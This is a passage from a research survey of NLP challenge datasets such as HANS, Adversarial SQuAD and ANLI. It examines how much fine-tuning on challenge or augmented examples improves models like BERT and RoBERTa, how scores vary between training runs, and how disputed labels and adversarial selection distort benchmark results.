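- If it is in the premise, answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697.

The pattern arises because Naik and colleagues' program produced neutral pairs by swapping the two sentences of an entailment, so the position of the phrase reveals the label. (By their description, the phrase should be in the premise of a neutral pair and the hypothesis of an entailment, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' count. The rules work equally well either way.) RoBERTa, which had never trained on this test, scored 65% on it. Because a model could learn the pattern by training on the test, a high score afterwards would be weak evidence of arithmetic ability, and the original low scores are more informative.

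Something similar probably happened with Adversarial SQuAD. The distractor is always the last sentence of the passage, so a model that learns to skip the last sentence will regain accuracy on the challenge set but lose some on ordinary passages, where that sentence sometimes contains the answer.

### How far inoculation can be trusted

The method needs a challenge set with reasonably balanced labels. Every pair in the antonym stress test is a contradiction, so a model can close the gap by always answering "contradiction". Liu and colleagues therefore left that test out of their main analysis.

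A failure to recover is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that learns nothing from 1,000 examples might learn from 100,000, or with a different learning rate. Liu and colleagues did try several learning rates, but they reported the one that scored best on the challenge set itself, which makes recoveries look slightly better than they would be in practice. These limitations matter more for intermediate results than for cases where 100 examples close nearly the whole gap.

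### Training runs that differ only by chance

A model's score on HANS, the set of templates that tests reliance on word overlap, varies widely between fine-tuning runs, but inoculation assumes that a model has one score on the challenge set. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

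All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. They all got the same 6,526 of its 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. But on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table gives accuracy in per cent on some of the non-entailed templates.

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
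| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14 | 41 | 70 |
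| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who trained BERT only once could have concluded either that it cannot distinguish who mentioned whom or that it usually can, depending on the run. But its failures on passives and on the main clause of an "unless" sentence hardly vary between runs, so a single run would have been enough to establish them for BERT-base trained in this way.

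Chien and Kalita's BERT-base got 73% on swapped subjects and objects, higher than any of these 100 runs, so the earlier discrepancy is probably due to some difference in setup and not just luck.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can produce many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 models by whether they did well or badly on the lexical overlap pairs, and found that the two groups lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. Basins are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by settings with higher error. The good and bad runs therefore seem to have settled on different solutions rather than on different points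 along one continuous scale.

### Why template tests vary so much

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, tested whether the problem extended beyond BERT and HANS. They trained each of eight NLI models ten times and scored every run on a dozen challenge sets. Adjusted for the size of each set, RoBERTa-large's scores on the numerical stress test varied 27 times as much as its scores on MultiNLI. Even two successive checkpoints of the same training run could score very differently on that test.

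Their explanation starts from a formula. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of examples. The variance of accuracy across runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the first sum covers single examples and the second covers all pairs with i < j. The first term is the wobble of individual answers, which mostly averages out in a big test set. The second is large when answers change together.

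When a model has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 pairs from one template right, the standard deviation of its accuracy depends on whether its answers are independent. If they are, the standard deviation is √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. If the model always gets all 1,000 right or all wrong, it is 50 points.

BERT's overall score on HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 points, but this would have been 0.10 if its answers to different examples had been independent. On MultiNLI, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18. Nearly all of the instability on HANS therefore comes from groups of examples whose results change together, and these groups correspond to the templates. Scores varied much less on challenge sets with more varied text, such as SNLI Hard.

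Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing the best checkpoint with part of the challenge set itself. That raised average scores (from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical test, for instance) but didn't reliably reduce the variation. They still think the sets are worth using if researchers train several copies of a model and report the two variance terms separately.

This precaution seems right, though some results don't need it. BERT's scores on AddSent, Jia and Liang's main test, had a standard deviation of 0.57 F1, far too small to explain a drop of 20 points or more. Prompted language models differ slightly because each usually comes from a single large training run, so a score on HANS describes that particular model and is poor evidence about its architecture.

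### Examples on which people disagree

Every score so far is based on the assumption that the gold label is right. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption by collecting 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs from five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true".

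If people disagreed only because some were careless, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one value. To test this, the researchers fitted two models to each pair's ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. For 20% of the pairs, there was a substantial second cluster. For example, some raters thought that swatting something has to be forceful, and others didn't.

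In a follow-up, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because a paragraph is also more tiring to read.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of a set of SNLI and MultiNLI development pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise is that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The old label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators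 chose neutral.

These pairs were already the most doubtful, and the changes affect only 4% to 5% of the full development sets. But strong models make their mistakes on such pairs. Across ChaosNLI, models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most annotator agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

Scoring against the old labels can also hide a difference between models and people. On the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large matched the old labels 67.4% of the time, and the majority vote of a new panel of 100 people matched them 66% of the time on a sample. Against the new labels, RoBERTa-large scored 63.5% and the panel scored 86%.

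The risk that a model fails because of a disputed label depends on how the challenge dataset was labelled. The labels in HANS follow from the grammar, and linguists accepted nearly all of them. The risk is greater when a dataset keeps only the crowd-labelled examples that models get wrong, because a disputed label is one reason a model gets an example wrong.

### Tests selected by a model's mistakes

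Suppose two models each answer 90% of a large pool of examples correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester builds a new test from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% on it and the second scores 90%, although neither model is better.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarially selected benchmarks partly because a developer can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes instead of fewer. Adversarial selection also removes examples that the original model already handles well, so a new model could lose those skills without losing points. They conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They oppose using such sets to rank models in general, but accept that small expert-made sets help diagnose specific faults.

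Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used a filtering program called AFLite. AFLite uses a chosen model (the adversary) to turn each example into a vector. It then trains many weak classifiers on those vectors and discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right. The researchers ran AFLite with 18 different adversaries and scored fully trained versions of the same 18 models on the remaining examples.

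The filtered sets were harder. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI development set, but none scored above 45% after filtering by the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. When a model was tested on a set filtered with its own pretrained version, it nearly always dropped several places in the ranking, and it never rose. Human annotators agreed less on the examples that survived stronger adversaries, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most disputed labels.

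Some of the change in the models' ranking was inevitable. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

Phang and colleagues have less evidence on examples that people wrote against a model, but it supports the same conclusion. They trained the models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, where writers had tried to fool RoBERTa-large, most models scored about as well as guessing, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large was clearly below chance. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets in ANLI or AdversarialQA, so Phang and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion about how much being the target lowers a model's score. They advise against judging how hard such a dataset is by the score of the model it was collected against.

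Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, calls absolute scores on adversarial datasets meaningless as a measure of ability, because people could be made to fail in the same way. Even a careful annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority, so a tester could collect only those examples and report that the annotator scores 0%.

ANLI's test examples were selected because the target model got them wrong, so low scores from that model and its close relatives are not evidence of how well they perform the task in general. The selection matters less for a model released years later, because it did not determine that model's score in advance. The later score still comes from a skewed sample of the task, but a rise from 56% to 78% over seven years does reflect improvement on the kinds of inference in that sample.

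### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman's larger complaint is about how later papers cite these results. Jia and Liang tested question-answering models that predate pretraining, but papers were still citing their results years later as evidence about neural networks in general. One of Bowman's examples is Linzen's 2020 paper, which cites the result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". By then the scores, given as F1 in the table, had changed considerably.

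| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-base (2018) | XLNet-base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the shortfall from a perfect score on AddSent halved, from 61 points to 31. XLNet still lost 20 points when a distracting sentence was added to the passage, but a reader who knew only the 2017 paper would have badly overestimated the weakness.

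Delay makes this worse. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None looked at a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT. Anyone surveying such a literature will compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of older ones. On one set of Winograd schemas, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, released less than two years later, scored 96%.

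Bowman accepts that hype is common but thinks exaggerating failures is a poor way to counter it, because people who can see that a system works will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, even when those researchers warn about real harms. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

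By that standard, the HANS scores for prompted models need a label too, since they stop at GPT-4o and its contemporaries.

### Whether good performance brings robustness

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue roughly that robustness may need no separate attention if newer models keep doing better on old challenge sets. They ran nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each example appeared in 24 versions, which combined two paraphrases of the prompt, two choices for the number of solved examples, three levels of random noise and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They counted a model as robust on an example if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

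Across models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the examples. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 versions right only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). The paper concludes that models become robust once they master a task, and that measuring robustness separately may deserve less effort.

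The correlation between accuracy and robustness is real, but it partly follows from how the two are defined. A model with 45% accuracy can answer all 24 versions correctly for at most 45% of the questions, so its robustness can exceed 45% only if it gives the same wrong answer to all 24 versions of some other questions. Treating the answers to different versions as independent also gives a weak baseline, because a question that is easy in one wording is usually easy in another.

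The paper also contains exceptions. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, scored within a point of each other on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, but the larger was robust on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. In results taken from another benchmark, on questions about financial tables, a small Llama model had the highest robustness score (0.63) but an accuracy of 4%. That benchmark measures robustness by how little a model's score changes, so a model that always fails would be rated very robust.

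The claim is hard to apply to challenge datasets, mainly because all 24 versions of a question have the same meaning, so the measure rewards a model for not changing its answer. The models Jia and Liang tested failed because they didn't react when the meaning changed, and BERT failed on HANS because it answered "entailment" almost regardless of the grammar. All of these models could look perfectly robust by this measure.

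Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no adversarial or challenge sets, and they say their conclusion may not extend to strong attacks or to edits that change the meaning. The 100 BERT runs suggest that it doesn't extend to HANS, at least for a model with 84% accuracy on MultiNLI. The runs had nearly identical MultiNLI accuracy, which didn't show which runs had learned to tell who visited whom in a sentence like "The doctor visited the lawyer." One could object that 84% isn't mastery. To find out whether the conclusion holds for models that have saturated a benchmark, researchers could compare several of them on edits that change the right answer.

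## Test-only releases and training examples made by rule

When a model fails a challenge dataset because its training data lacked the right examples, the obvious remedy is to add them, but many challenge datasets were released without training examples. The table shows what was released with eight of the main datasets.

| Dataset | Test examples | Training examples of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
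| Adversarial SQuAD | 3,560 (AddSent) and 1,787 (AddOneSent) | none, but code to generate rough ones |
| Hard subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI | the test pairs that fastText labelled wrongly | none |
| Glockner and colleagues' one-word edits | 8,193 | none |
| Stress tests | six tests, with 7,596 pairs in the number test | none, but code to generate the tests |
| HANS | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Contrast sets | 339 to 974 edits for each of the five reading datasets | none |
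| ANLI | 6,400, half of them for development | 162,865 |
| AdversarialQA | 6,000, half of them for development | 30,000 |

Five of the eight datasets have no training examples, so the claim that challenge datasets were test-only is true of most of them but not a general rule. The HANS repository has a second file of training data, with 1,000 new examples for each of the 30 templates, though HANS is easily mistaken for a test-only set.

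Adversarial SQuAD is a borderline case of a test-only release. The version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is called *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD* and draws only on SQuAD's development set. But Jia and Liang also published programs that generate AddSent sentences for SQuAD's training set in a little over two hours, without the crowd workers' corrections. The Hugging Face counts include unaltered questions, so the 1,787 examples in AddOneSent are probably the 1,000 sampled questions plus 787 altered copies.

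It is hard to say how typical these eight sets are. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) surveyed 69 papers on weaknesses in NLI and reading-comprehension data and models, but counted them by task and method, not by whether they supplied training data.

### Reasons for releasing only a test

Most of the datasets' makers wanted to diagnose models. As Schlegel and colleagues explain, a test without training examples shows which skills a model learned from its usual training data. With a matching training set, researchers can test whether a model of that design can learn the skill at all. Naik and colleagues released their stress tests "for future evaluation", and training on those tests would spoil them as a measure of what models learn from MultiNLI.

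Making training sets with human help would also have been expensive. In AddSent, five workers correct each sentence and three more check the results. That means up to 5,000 corrections for 1,000 test questions, but it would mean up to about 438,000 for the roughly 88,000 questions in SQuAD's training set, and Jia and Liang called the cost prohibitive. Contrast sets need experts, who at their usual pace would take roughly 500 to 1,500 hours to write 30,000 training examples.

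A program generates the stress tests, so cost can't explain why they are test-only. But a model trained on examples that follow a test's pattern can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, a model trained on pairs like those in the number test can do well by checking where "more than" or "less than" appears, without comparing any numbers.

### Retraining on AddSent's sentences

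Jia and Liang faced this problem in 2017. They generated a rough AddSent sentence for each SQuAD training question and trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

Jia and Liang then changed two things about the test that shouldn't matter to a careful reader. They put the misleading sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end, and they replaced the list of fake answers, so that a question about a person got "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this variant, AddSentMod, retraining raised the score only from 34.3 to 39.2. That recovered 12% of the loss, compared with 87% on AddSent. They concluded that BiDAF had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The same doubt applies to ELECTRA's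 later success on AddSent, which also followed training on AddSent examples.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues from the training sentences. Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts the misleading sentence at a random point in the passage. It takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same answer type, so the fake answer to a question about a place can be any of the places in the training data. They trained a stronger model based on BiDAF, with altered examples making up 20% of its training data. The table gives F1 scores.

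| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent (end of passage) | Beginning | Random position | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

These results separate the effects of the two changes that Jia and Liang had made together. Moving the added sentence to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore relied mostly on position. A model trained with the sentence always at the beginning had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.8 when the sentence was at the beginning and 60.2 when it was at the end.

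Random placement works because the real answer remains about as likely to be in the last sentence, or any other, as in ordinary SQuAD passages, so skipping a particular position doesn't help a model.

Training on AddSentDiverse lowered the model's score on ordinary SQuAD questions by about a point. Wang and Bansal recovered most of that loss by marking each word in the question or passage that had a WordNet synonym or antonym in the other text. They write that these marks improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training. Their scores don't really support this, since the marks added about two points on AddSent both with adversarial training (77.0 to 78.9) and without it (42.5 to 44.6).

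Of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent, 64% were on questions it also got wrong without the added sentence, so there was little left to gain on this test. But every test in the table uses misleading sentences made from the question by AddSent's rules. The model had learned to reject such sentences wherever they appeared, which was much more than BiDAF had learned, but a different kind of distractor might still mislead it.

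### Cues that the rules create

Editing sentences by rule can produce new artifacts, much as crowd workers' habits did. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) turned SNLI hypotheses into the passive, which keeps the label. "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman." To make word order matter, they also swapped the two nouns in entailed hypotheses, producing "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and labelled the result a contradiction. Unlike most makers of challenge data at the time, they prepared training, validation and test sets.

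Before retraining, DAM, ESIM and the first GPT model got between 1% and 5% of the swapped sentences right. Training on 39,482 swapped sentences and 129,832 ordinary passives raised ESIM to 98% and GPT to 99%. DAM, which ignores word order, got 50%. But a hypothesis-only model trained on the same data got 96% of the swapped sentences right, because a swapped sentence such as one in which an umbrella uses a woman is absurd regardless of the premise. ESIM and GPT may have learned to detect absurd sentences without comparing the word order of the premise and hypothesis.

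Kim and colleagues therefore tried swapping people's names in claims from FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. A reader who hasn't seen the evidence would find "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name" as plausible as the reverse. The hypothesis-only model got only 16% of these examples right. With retraining, ESIM's accuracy rose from 3% to 62% and GPT's from 0% to 75%. These lower scores are better evidence that the models had learned something about word order, though the test had only 69 examples.

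### Training on HANS's templates

HANS uses only nouns and verbs that make sense together in either order, which avoids absurd sentences. McCoy and colleagues added the 30,000 HANS-like training examples to MultiNLI, making it about 8% larger, and retrained their four models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. DAM still got 74% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs wrong, as expected of a model that doesn't use word order. On MultiNLI, BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points, while DAM lost 6.4 and SPINN lost 3.1.

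A perfect score is weak evidence because the training and test sentences came from the same 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each time withholding a different six templates from the training data and testing the models on those six. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on some of the withheld templates.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Trained on MultiNLI only | Trained on the other templates too |
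|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | not entailed | 8 | 84 |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. | The lawyers advised the manager. | entailed | 100 | 96 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | not entailed | 25 | 97 |
| The tourists by the actor called the authors. | The tourists called the authors. | entailed | 100 | 100 |
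| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | not entailed | 49 | 100 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | entailed | 100 | 3 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | entailed | 100 | 0 |

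BERT did well on both labels for sentences with adverbs and for those with phrases like "behind the manager", so it had learned something more general than the templates in its training data. It had probably learned the difference between "certainly" and "probably" in pretraining, and this training data led it to apply that difference.

The model's 100% score on "unless" is misleading, because it also rejected 97% of the valid inferences from "because". It seems to have learned to reject any inference to the clause after an opening conjunction. This may come from a template that stayed in the training data, with premises such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which doesn't entail that the actors presented the professors.

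The passives are the clearest case of learning a template. In separate experiments, McCoy and colleagues withheld the valid and the invalid passive inferences from the training data. BERT rejected every valid passive inference when the training data had only invalid ones, and accepted every invalid one when the data had only valid ones. It had learned which label goes with a passive premise, but nothing about who did what to whom.

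BERT's average accuracy on templates absent from its training data rose from 12% to 56% for the 15 non-entailed templates but fell from 98% to 73% for the 15 entailed ones. The combined average therefore rose only from 55% to 64%, compared with 100% when the training data included every template.

Training on the full set of HANS-like examples also helped BERT with Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, a construction that HANS doesn't contain. BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, and it still got all the entailed pairs right. On the long non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues attributed the difference to length, since most HANS sentences are short.

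### A few hundred swapped sentences

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT already represents the difference between subjects and objects, as McCoy and colleagues thought, but doesn't use it for inference. If so, a few training examples of one construction, rather than 30,000, should be enough to teach BERT to use it, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. If BERT lacks this information, it should need many examples of each construction.

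Min and colleagues' most successful rule swaps the subject and object of a single MultiNLI sentence. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes the premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" becomes a hypothesis that it doesn't entail. Some of the labels are wrong, since "The buyer met the seller", for example, does entail "The seller met the buyer". Min and colleagues accepted this noise, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

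They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MultiNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times for each amount. The table shows the average accuracy (%) on parts of HANS. The baseline comes from the 100 BERT runs that differed only by chance.

| HANS pairs | Correct label | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | not entailed | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
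| All lexical overlap | not entailed | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| All lexical overlap | entailed | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Overlap with relative clauses | not entailed | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Overlap with relative clauses | entailed | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| Passives | not entailed | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Passives | entailed | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |
| All subsequence | not entailed | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| All subsequence | entailed | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |

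The 405 pairs amount to about 0.1% of MultiNLI's training set, but they were enough to teach BERT that subjects and objects aren't interchangeable. BERT can't have relied on absurd hypotheses to do this, because HANS has none.

The benefit extended to relative clauses, as in "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", which doesn't entail that the banker called the tourists. Adding 1,215 pairs raised BERT's average accuracy over the two labels for such sentences from 66% to 86%. For subsequence pairs, the average rose only from 52% to 54%, so most of the improvement on the non-entailed ones came from BERT rejecting inferences more often in general. For passives, the average fell from about 51% to 40%.

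Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have taught it to represent passives well. That fits the HANS experiments, in which BERT mastered passives only when its training data had 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples. When trained with 1,215 added passive sentences made from MultiNLI, BERT still got only 1% of HANS's non-entailed passives right, fewer than when the added sentences had swapped subjects and objects.

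The choice of premise also mattered. When the researchers paired the swapped sentence with its original MultiNLI premise ("There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection"), accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs reached only 44%. This is probably because the original premise often shares fewer words with the hypothesis, which makes the pair weaker evidence against the overlap heuristic. Pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels gave no reliable improvement over the baseline.

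### Changing one property at a time

A model can learn a phenomenon in some respects but only the template in others. For instance, what BERT learned about word order carried over to new vocabulary and relative clauses, but not to passives or long comparisons. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) studied this directly in *Diversify Your Datasets*, using training and test sets that differ in one chosen property.

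They started with premises from MultiNLI, replaced at least four phrases in each with blanks, and had crowd workers write six phrases for each blank. Combining these phrases gave hundreds of premises with the same structure. A program then made the hypotheses. For example, one premise says that some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land. The program made the entailed hypothesis that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, and the contradictory hypothesis that they have promised to lend Italy. Other pairs tested numbers, such as whether a marriage that lasted more than 7 years lasted more than 2.

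After training on MultiNLI alone, BERT-base got nearly all the entailed "lend" pairs right but only 2% of the contradictions. Training on up to 4,000 examples raised its accuracy on the contradictions to about 90%. The number pairs required about 10,000 examples, and training on them lowered the model's MultiNLI score by up to 6.5 points. Under Liu and colleagues' method of fine-tuning on challenge examples, both results would be evidence of a gap in MultiNLI rather than a weakness in BERT.

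The results differed when the properties were varied separately. For the "lend" pairs, BERT did about as well on verbs missing from the added examples as on verbs included in them, so it had not just learned facts about particular verbs. But after training on short, simple sentences, it did noticeably worse on long, nested ones, while training on complex sentences worked for both. Training data for this construction therefore needs variety in sentence structure more than variety in verbs.

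The results for numbers were the reverse, with sentence structure making a difference of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples. But when all the training numbers were between 30 and 49, BERT stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples, and seemed to have stopped improving. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it mostly memorised the training pairs. There are at most 400 ordered pairs of numbers between 30 and 49, so each would appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

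They call this an inherent weakness of the model, but their first experiment with numbers gives some reason to doubt that. It used numbers from 2 to 999, which allow nearly a million ordered pairs, and BERT was almost perfect after training on 100,000 examples. Unless the numbers were bunched in a small part of that range, most of the test pairs must have been new to BERT. Training on a wider range of numbers may therefore teach BERT to compare them, at least within that range.

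## Training examples written by people or generated by models

A program can generate unlimited training examples, but BERT often learned little from them beyond the program's templates. Examples written by people cost more but are more varied, so they might teach a model something more general.

### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its passage, so a system can pick the span that best fits the question without checking whether the passage supports that answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore had crowd workers write 53,775 questions that the passage doesn't answer, 43,498 of them for training. For each question, the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question "What was the name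 of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer because the passage doesn't give the treaty's name, but the Act is a plausible wrong answer.

On the unanswerable questions, a system gets full marks if it declines to answer and none otherwise. After training on all the new training questions, the best system in the study scored 66.3 F1 on the combined test set, SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that never answers. BiDAF, by contrast, had recovered most of its loss on AddSent after training on AddSent's sentences.

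The researchers also made unanswerable questions in two cheaper ways. One applied AddSent's word swaps to existing questions, and the other paired questions with a different paragraph from the same article. When trained and tested on the swapped questions, the same system scored 89.6 F1, and on the mismatched paragraphs it scored 83.0. On the human-written questions in the development set, it scored 67.6. In a sample of 100 of those, only 41 relied on antonyms or exchanged names, numbers and dates, the changes that AddSent's rules can make. (Another seven turned out to be answerable, so label errors account for a little of the difficulty.)

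Unanswerable questions written by people are evidently harder for systems to learn to recognise than generated ones. But each system was tested only on the kind it had trained on, so these scores don't show which training set helps systems generalise best.

### Training on Adversarial NLI

ANLI's 162,865 training examples allow a better test, because models trained on them can also be evaluated on older challenge sets. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy, as reported by Nie and colleagues.

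| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

FEVER accounts for about 6 of the 26 points gained on round 1 and for almost nothing on the later rounds. The larger training set doesn't explain the rest, because accuracy also rose when Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MultiNLI with ANLI and kept the total number of examples the same. Accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% on round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% on round 3. Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by no more than 0.1 points.

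Training on one round helped much less with the next. BERT's results are the clearest evidence, since writers targeted it only in round 1. Adding round 1's training examples raised its accuracy on round 2 from 28.9% to 32.6%, and on round 3 from 28.8% to 29.3%. Adding round 2's examples as well raised its accuracy on round 3 to 33.4%, about what guessing would get. Only round 3's own training examples raised it much further, to 46.1%. The new kinds of text in round 3 may account for part of the difficulty.

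The benefit for older challenge sets was also narrow. Adding ANLI to a RoBERTa model's training data of SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER raised accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on the number stress test and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. It changed accuracy by half a point or less on SNLI Hard and the matched versions of the other four stress tests. This comparison therefore doesn't support Nie and colleagues' claim that ANLI also helps with negation and word overlap. The gain on numbers is easier to believe, because ANLI's first two rounds contain many dates and ages.

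Most of ANLI's training examples did not fool a model. When Nie and colleagues compared equal-sized samples, they found that verified errors were much more useful for training than unverified examples, especially in later rounds.

### Adversarial questions against ordinary ones

In question answering, the difficulty of adversarial questions affects what a model learns from them. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, and on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives F1 scores, including those on the DROP questions whose answer is a span and on a similar part of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

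| Trained on | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Questions against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Questions against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

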